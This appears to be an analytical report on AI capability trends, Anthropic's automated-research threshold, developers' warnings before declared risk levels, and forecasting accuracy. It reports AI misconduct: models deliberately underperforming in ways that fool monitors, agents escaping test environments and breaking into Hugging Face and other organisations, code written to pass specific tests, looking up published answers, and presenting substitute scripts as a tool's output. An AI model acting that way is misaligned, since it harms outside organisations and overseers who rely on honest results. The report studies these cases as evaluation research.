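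All of these tests are easier than self-replication in the real world. AISI tests one skill at a time in controlled environments, but a real attempt would require a model to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try. By the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. RepliBench is therefore more useful as an early sign of the capability than as evidence of an immediate danger. The published scores also end before the large cyber gains of 2026.

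A model that tends to evade human control might fail self-replication tests on purpose. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By the end of 2025, it hadn't caught a model doing this unprompted, but some of its detection methods worked less well on harder tasks.

### How Anthropic measures automated research

AISI also tests models on software engineering, which makes up much of the daily work of AI research. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed tasks that take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 the best models completed over 40% of them. The most striking figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own models and research.

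In one of Anthropic's tests, a model speeds up code that trains an AI model. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a 17-fold rise in 11 months, or a doubling every 2.7 months.

A speed-up of this size depends partly on how inefficient the original code was. Making code faster is also a small part of a researcher's job. If researchers spent a tenth of their time on it, a model that did it instantly would save them only that tenth. The skill is easier to train than most because a computer can easily check the result.

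Anthropic's other measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put this at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. It used its own models to rate the work, so a change in the raters could shift the result. A project counts only when Claude goes from assisting to leading, so a moderate improvement could move many projects past that threshold within a few months. Staff may also have become more willing to hand work over, which would raise the share even if the model's skill stayed the same.

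The remaining work may be much harder, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude was a quarter of the way to replacing Anthropic's researchers. In June Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

The amount of code staff produce is another rough indicator. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa, 2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output under every economic model he tried, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption is a big one, since AI-written code may be longer than necessary.

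Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions in a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

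### A threshold for the speed of progress

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is to have a model that could replace its whole research and engineering staff without costing much more than they do.

The second concerns the pace of progress across models. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress to double, making "as much progress in one year" as the baseline pace would bring in two. Doubling each researcher's productivity isn't enough. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account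 for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

This threshold is a rate of progress, so measuring it takes several models, whereas most capability thresholds are levels that a single model can reach. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. After three months, the newest model is less than 4 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models are about 3 to 5 points wide, so nobody could be confident of the change that early. By the time the evidence is clear, the company has been working at the faster pace for months.

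### From "less than a factor of 2" to 1.9

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe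 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

The public version's description of 1.97 as "less than 2" was accurate but gave the wrong impression, because the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap between the figure and the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration overall.

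In the Claude Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card. In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put it at 1.7 times. On 2 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

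METR published its own study three days later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved about 15 interviews and access to internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

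The 1.9-times speed-up is the ratio of the new rate to the old one, so it depends equally on both. One commentator's reading of METR's chart puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. If the old rate had been 18, the speed-up would be only 1.6 times. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic had an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025, and because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months.

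METR also informally polled staff who used the most capable internal model, and they said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers little weight because people gave them quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

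### How unreleased models changed the slope

The rise from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9 in METR's study came from adding models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR calls them Model 2 (which finished training in July 2026), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October).

A few extra models can matter this much because of when they were released. Claude Mythos Preview was about 6 points above Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year. That gap could reflect a one-time jump or faster progress that had started some months earlier. The table shows how far above the old trend the best model should be in each case, assuming the faster rate was 1.9 times the old one and began in October 2025.

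| Date | One-time jump | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 points | 6 points |
| July 2026 | 6 points | 9 points |
| October 2026 | 6 points | 12 points |

A single step at Mythos Preview and a change in the rate of improvement would produce the same score in April. Only later models can distinguish the two explanations, and the latest ones were internal. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step with no change in the rate afterwards, but that the internal models rule this out.

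The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. On this reading, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time jump. The analysis is informal and covers few models, but METR's own result also varies widely with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9.

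Outsiders who see only released models face two separate errors, and the error in the slope is the smaller one. The hypothetical developer in the slower case had 24 months of warning. If progress speeds up 1.7 times, that warning shrinks to about 14 months, and at 1.9 times it shrinks to between 12 and 13. Both are still longer than the 11 months the developer needs to prepare.

The larger error is in the starting point. If the company's strongest internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, three months of warning have already passed. An outsider would then think 14 months were left when there were fewer than 10. This matters most for automated research, because an internal model can speed up research even if it is never released to customers.

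The lead isn't always that large. By dprkay's reading, two of the unreleased models differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Newer models also don't do better on every test. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8%, but Mythos 5, which came after Mythos Preview, scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes these scores from the company's August report, so outsiders did get at least one result for an unreleased model, though after a delay.

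### Is AI causing the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The public can't check this attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

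*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Coding agents were too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted the same training method a year later. If AI-assisted research had added a second doubling to the first, progress at the frontier as a whole should have sped up fourfold, and it hasn't.

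Public data partly supports this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that either Anthropic's early scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

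The two explanations imply different trends. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its rate should settle at the new level or fall back as the gains run out. If AI is doing more of the research each month, the rate should keep rising, and other companies with similar tools should speed up too. METR's remark about recent growth rates points towards the second explanation, but Anthropic's redactions make it impossible to judge how strongly. One year of data is also too short to show that the rate is rising. For now, AI probably contributes substantially to Anthropic's pace, but the 80% figure is little more than METR's best guess.

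### Cotra's reading and Anthropic's reply

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after the study, argues that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold. Progress had roughly doubled, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted text.

She also calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers for this to be true. A model's capability grows with training compute and with better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. If compute grows as before and total progress doubles, better methods have to supply all of the extra growth:

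**required speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth from compute ÷ growth from methods)**

If compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much as methods, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress depends equally on the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, her range of a 2 to 3 times speed-up in methods therefore requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this requirement to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

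Cotra's result is close to the 12-fold gain that the staff reported, but METR considers the staff's answers unreliable and her figure depends heavily on the square root, so the agreement is limited evidence. If labour mattered more than experiments, a much smaller gain would be enough. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic's policy treats doubling progress as much harder than doubling productivity.

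Whether 1.9 meets a threshold of 2 is a matter of judgement. The interval extends well below and well above 2. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much, which may have been faster than the average over METR's baseline period. But the policy only requires that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of it. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of that wording, though the measurements alone don't prove it.

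Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the company's first reply on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

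Anthropic gave a firmer answer on 10 November, when it stated in a second amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

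Judging a threshold like this one by expected progress has a clear advantage, because waiting for certainty would probably make Anthropic respond too late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Meeting the threshold triggers plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for concerning behaviour by staff and models, and test models' alignment more thoroughly. These measures would be much less useful if they started after the acceleration.

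But outsiders have even less information than before. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study, and it hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the decision is well founded or overcautious.

### Much shorter horizons on real research

The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on what other companies have published about their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI released monthly success rates for AI on real tasks inside the company, sorted by task length, and extended the series in November. Google released similar figures for one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

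METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours. Forecasters extend METR's series to newer models by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting about five points as one doubling of the time horizon. Naam finds that the resulting estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that people who extrapolate from them greatly overestimate how soon AI will do research on its own.

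Part of the gap comes from METR's human completion times, because a specialist might work ten times faster, as Naam accepts. Dividing his gaps by ten still leaves a substantial factor of between three and four.

The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. If 10% of tasks are impossible for such reasons, a model has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, this alone would make its 80% horizon 3.3 times shorter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures and says that other reasonable adjustments wouldn't change his main conclusions, but a small error in the share of impossible tasks would change his 16-minute figure substantially.

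Correcting for how staff choose tasks is harder. As models improve, researchers may give them longer and more ambiguous work, so success rates rise slowly even while ability rises fast. Success rates can also overstate ability if staff withhold tasks they expect a model to fail. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like real research.

Models with short time horizons could still speed up research a lot. METR's interviewees at Anthropic said that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute jobs a day and checks the results could get much more done, even if the model nearly always failed at a week-long project. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against near-term full automation than against METR's estimate of the current pace.

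A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which models would close in 18 months if their horizon on real research doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's latest series reportedly does. If it grows much more slowly, as OpenAI's did between June and October, automated research could be years further off than the benchmarks suggest. However, OpenAI's figures cover only four months, and Google's cover a single period, which can't show a trend. Anthropic has published no comparable monthly figures, so nobody can check whether real research tasks show the same acceleration as its index.

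## What earlier models had shown before each declared threshold

When a developer declares that a model has reached a capability threshold, anyone can check the reports on the developer's earlier models for precursors. If dangerous capabilities rise gradually and visibly, those reports should usually show scores above zero on the same or a similar test, or contain written warnings from the developer. Someone may also have forecast the date.

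### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds tighter security and classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

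Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company hadn't determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher level unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same launch, improved more modestly and stayed under ASL-2.

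The testers' remark sounds like a description of a jump, but the predecessor's scores were already fairly high. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives these results, with the levels that Anthropic had chosen as signs that a model might need ASL-3:

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Level pointing to ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for a plan to acquire a biological weapon, written with the model's help | 50% and 57% in two groups | 80% |
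| That score divided by the score without a model | about 2.1 | 5 or more (2.8 or less was acceptable) |
| Virology task with 13 parts | 69.7% | over 80% (under 50% would rule it out) |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The clearest measured precursor is the model's score on the virology task. It fell in the range where Anthropic could neither rule ASL-3 in nor rule it out, about ten points below the upper limit.

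The fivefold level for written plans could not be reached, because participants without a model averaged 24% and 27%, and even a perfect score would have been only 4.2 and 3.7 times those averages. Anthropic's 80% average was attainable, and one participant scored 91%.

Anthropic also warned in the system card that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. It released the card with the model on 24 February 2025, 87 days before the ASL-3 announcement. Wu described the launch the same day in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025). On 19 March, 64 days before the announcement, Anthropic repeated that its models were getting closer to the threshold. It gave no date in either warning, but in February it correctly identified the next model generation.

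Anthropic based that warning on its recent weapons-related tests as a whole, which showed a model that was already giving better advice and making fewer mistakes in critical steps. The level of the scores was more informative here than the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same as the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on virology troubleshooting, on the weapons questions and in the planning trial, so extending the line between the two models would have predicted almost no change and would not have led to the warning.

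After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It then offered rewards to outsiders who could get past the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could find weaknesses before Opus 4 came out. This preparation was sensible, but it makes the successful warning less impressive as a prediction, because Anthropic had already decided to add the safeguards it had warned it might need.

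Anthropic's current policy has a level called CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons. It overlaps with much of the 2025 threshold, so counting it as a separate crossing would largely count the same capability twice.

### OpenAI's High level in biology, July 2025

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats.

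On 17 July 2025 OpenAI applied this level to ChatGPT agent, a product in which a model browses the web and operates a computer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition and called its decision precautionary. It pointed to a small improvement over models that were "already on the cusp" of High. It argued that each recent gain might look minor in isolation, but that together such gains could take a model across the threshold. This is the most explicit support for the gradual view in any of the declarations.

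ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions. It had the best score on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell below the median expert score of 42%. On the 25 questions SecureBio tried from its virology test, the agent did the same as OpenAI's o3.

SecureBio did find a difference on tasks that require a lot of searching. It chose ten very hard questions that depend on finding obscure publications and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. A model no better than o3 would get four or more about 5% of the time, so the improvement was probably real. The agent also got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models in a task about acquiring a pathogen. SecureBio thought the agent's ability to combine many sources gave it some new capabilities useful to an attacker,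 even though most of its scores had barely changed.

On 25 February 2025, 142 days before the July declaration, OpenAI published a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross this threshold "in the near future". Anthropic had given a similar warning a day earlier.

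On 18 June, OpenAI repeated that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, as expecting this of "some of the successors" of o3. OpenAI still gave no date, and the declaration came 29 days later, leaving very little time for anyone who started preparing only after the June warning.

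The phrase "near future" didn't specify which model generation would cross the threshold either. In April, between the first warning and the declaration, OpenAI released o3 and judged it below High in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a government that expected the next major model to reach High would have been wrong.

### OpenAI's High level in cyber, February 2026

OpenAI defines High capability in cyber as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model can do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

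OpenAI first applied this level on 5 February 2026, to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three indicator tests. Professional-level hacking puzzles measure whether a model can find flaws and write exploits, a public benchmark called CVE-Bench measures consistency, and a cyber range measures whether the model can carry out complete attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High, so it again declared the level because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it.

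On two of these tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each per model, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked the necessary operational consistency. If that judgement depended mainly on CVE-Bench, a change too small to distinguish from chance moved OpenAI's models into a new risk category. Any fixed cut-off will sometimes separate two nearly identical models, so a new official level is poor evidence of a jump in capability, though this doesn't make the decision wrong.

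In February 2025, 345 days before the declaration, deep research solved 47% of OpenAI's professional-level cybersecurity puzzles without web access. OpenAI described how it was preparing its tests and safeguards for High risk, but didn't say that a model would soon cross the threshold in cyber. In July 2025 no OpenAI model could complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer, even with hints. OpenAI also tracked progress on intermediate steps, and the models found the relevant servers and occasionally a username and password.

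OpenAI judged a later model, GPT-5-Codex, stronger in cyber than its predecessors but still below High. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it expected models to cross the High threshold in cyber "in the near future". A model crossed it 79 days later. There was again an intermediate model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI called significantly stronger in cyber but left below High.

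Outside testers found clear limits to GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities. It never completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports strong results on individual tasks but no completed scenarios on CyScenarioBench, a test of longer operations. Irregular described High as a conservative position for releasing a model. About two months later, GPT-5.5 sometimes completed the attack on AISI's network, so OpenAI's February declaration gave early warning of complete attacks of that kind.

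### OpenAI's Critical level in cyber, September 2026

Critical is a much higher threshold. In the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, with tools but without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

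On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released, had reached this level. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at Critical. The 25 days between the two statements gave OpenAI and others some time to prepare for the release, but both statements concern the same model, so they aren't evidence about whether earlier models had shown warning signs.

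The 208 days since the High declaration are more relevant to progress between models. In February, outsiders learned that OpenAI's models might have reached High, the lower of two levels, and could reasonably infer that Critical was the next one to watch. But the whole period shouldn't count as notice, because a High rating isn't a warning that a coming model might reach Critical, and the levels' definitions don't show how far apart they are.

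In February, OpenAI declared High because it could not rule out that level. In August, it said it could not rule out Critical but did not declare it until 25 days later. By the February standard, the Critical crossing would date from 7 August, 183 days after High.

Whether earlier models showed measurable early signs depended on the test. In April, for example, GPT-5.5 completed three runs on AISI's range. That same month, 147 days before OpenAI's declaration, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could skillfully find and exploit unknown flaws, an ability that closely resembles part of OpenAI's definition of Critical. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardest range, so a developer who relied on completed runs there would have seen no sign in that older model.

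Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to compare with OpenAI's levels. Anterola and colleagues point out that it depends on whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's levels depend on what the model can do, so a model could meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind also uses alert levels to show when a model is approaching a threshold. Reaching an alert level counts as a warning, not as a threshold crossing.

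### The record so far

The table compares these cases and adds Anthropic's threshold for a twofold acceleration in AI progress.

| Declaration | Earlier measured result | Written warning | Notice | Forecast of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards, 22 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a virology task where over 80% pointed to ASL-3 | 24 February 2025, about the next model | 87 days | None, though Anthropic named the right generation |
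| OpenAI, High in biology, 17 July 2025 | o3 scored about the same on most tests | 25 February and 18 June 2025 | 142 and 29 days | Only "near future" |
| OpenAI, High in cyber, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, against 90% for the new model | 18 November 2025 | 79 days | Only "near future" |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber, 1 September 2026 | GPT-5.5 finished AISI's company range in 3 of 10 runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol never finished the hardest range | 7 August 2026, about the same model | 25 days, or 208 since High | The August statement was about current ability |
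| Anthropic, twofold acceleration, 10 November 2026 | Estimate just below 2 for the July models | 2 November 2026 | 8 days | Only "imminently" |

Every row has measured precursors, although the evidence for Critical is mixed. For each of the three declarations from May 2025 to February 2026, the developer also gave a written warning 79 to 142 days ahead, while discussing an earlier model. None of these warnings included a date.

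These warnings came between two and a half and five months before the declarations, while the hypothetical developer from earlier needed six months just to build its safeguards. Real developers had started earlier. By June 2025, for example, OpenAI had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on many models, including o3. The public warnings are a better measure of how much time outsiders had, because a hospital, a software company or a government department that learned of the risk only from a system card had a few months at most.

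A warning without a date is also hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI's models had taken another year to reach High in cyber, OpenAI could still have called that the near future. Anthropic took more of a risk of being wrong by naming its next model, though it claimed only a "substantial probability".

### Problems with this check

All three declarations that came with ample warning from earlier models were precautionary. The developers said they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, but none claimed to have shown that the model had it. If a model became dangerous only later, the real warning was longer than the table suggests. If that model never gained the capability, the table records when the developer could no longer rule it out, rather than when the model crossed the threshold.

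This uncertainty is mild evidence against large jumps, because a developer should find it easier to say when a model has gone from far below a threshold to far above it. But weak tests would produce the same uncertainty. Anthropic noted in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

The same companies wrote the warnings, designed most of the tests and made the declarations. They had reason to keep their declarations consistent with their warnings. A company that has told the public to expect a High model soon will find it easier to apply that label to a borderline case, and will look prepared when it does. I don't see how anyone could use the published record to separate that effect from a genuine prediction.

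Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds are worded vaguely, which leaves further room for judgement. Anthropic also keeps some of its biology thresholds and results private because it considers them sensitive. That is reasonable, but outsiders can therefore check only part of the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.

Companies also revised their rules and tests during this period. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, between its first warning about biology and the July declaration. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company said its systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. The revision probably didn't change the outcome for biology, because the High threshold meant meaningful help for novices both before and after it.

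The changes to the cyber tests matter more. In July 2025 OpenAI switched to a harder set of hacking puzzles, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, so older scores aren't comparable. It then added scenarios to its cyber range several times. OpenAI introduced its set of three indicator tests in November 2025, in the same system card as the warning. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three less than three months later, so there was hardly time for a series of scores on the full set.

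Later corrections can move a model across a reference line. OpenAI originally put o3 with web browsing at 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42%. It later lowered o3's score to below the median expert's after further work to remove the effect of answers found online.

The most serious problem is that the table includes only thresholds that somebody had set. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyber attacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. About six weeks after that version took effect, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose gain in exploit writing is the strongest candidate for a jump. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross, so a check of declared thresholds leaves out the case that would count most against gradual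 progress.

Five declarations from two companies are also a small sample. Three had a written warning about a later model. Even if developers gave such warnings before only 37% of crossings, three out of three would have one by chance about 5% of the time. The cases aren't independent either, since OpenAI made two of the declarations and the two biology warnings came a day apart, when both companies were seeing similar results on similar tests.

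### The 2026 incidents and what scores miss

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

By April 2026, models could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A tester could infer from this that a similar model might do real damage if it escaped the test, but couldn't tell from capability scores alone whether it would try. Two models with the same score may behave very differently when they find a way out.

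Reports on earlier models' behaviour contain better clues. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an "excessive focus on passing tests" and sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic advised users to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

In the same month, OpenAI found that deep research often solved hacking puzzles by finding published solutions on the web. When OpenAI excluded attempts where the model had found hints or answers, the model's success rate fell from 57% to 39% on college-level puzzles and from 30% to 18% on professional ones. The model was allowed to browse, so this was far less serious than a break-in, but it still got flags without doing what the puzzles were meant to test.

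That summer, SecureBio saw ChatGPT agent take another kind of shortcut. The agent couldn't install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their results as the tool's own. OpenAI noted that o3 had done something similar. By mid-2026, METR and AISI were both finding that models cheated on their tests.

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That fits the older pattern of models trying to score well in ways their testers didn't intend. Models looking for a shortcut could search for an old answer in early 2025, but in 2026 they could break into a company. Together, the cyber scores and the reports of cheating gave good reason to worry about such an incident, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

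To establish a trend in bad behaviour, testers would need to give each model generation the same opportunities to break the rules and record how often it took them, rather than rely on scattered reports. Even then, a model might behave differently if it recognised the test or if a mistake in the set-up gave it an unplanned opportunity.

Developers can reduce the danger by isolating each test as if the model might succeed, which doesn't require predicting what the model will do. They have to set up the isolation before the first run, because a cyber test that reveals a new skill also gives the model its first chance to use it.

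## How well forecasts from the trends have held up

The warning-time formula assumes that a trend will continue, but researchers fitted the trend lines in earlier sections after seeing the results. They could choose the starting date, axis and curve shape that best fit the points. Before the later results are known, several lines may fit about equally well and give very different forecasts. For example, AISI's estimated doubling time for its cyber horizon fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. A developer that planned by the first estimate would have expected 1.7 times as much warning as the second implied.

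In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario with specific predictions in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade. Across all the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

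### Too late on the virology test, too early in the laboratory

The largest recorded forecasting error is in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

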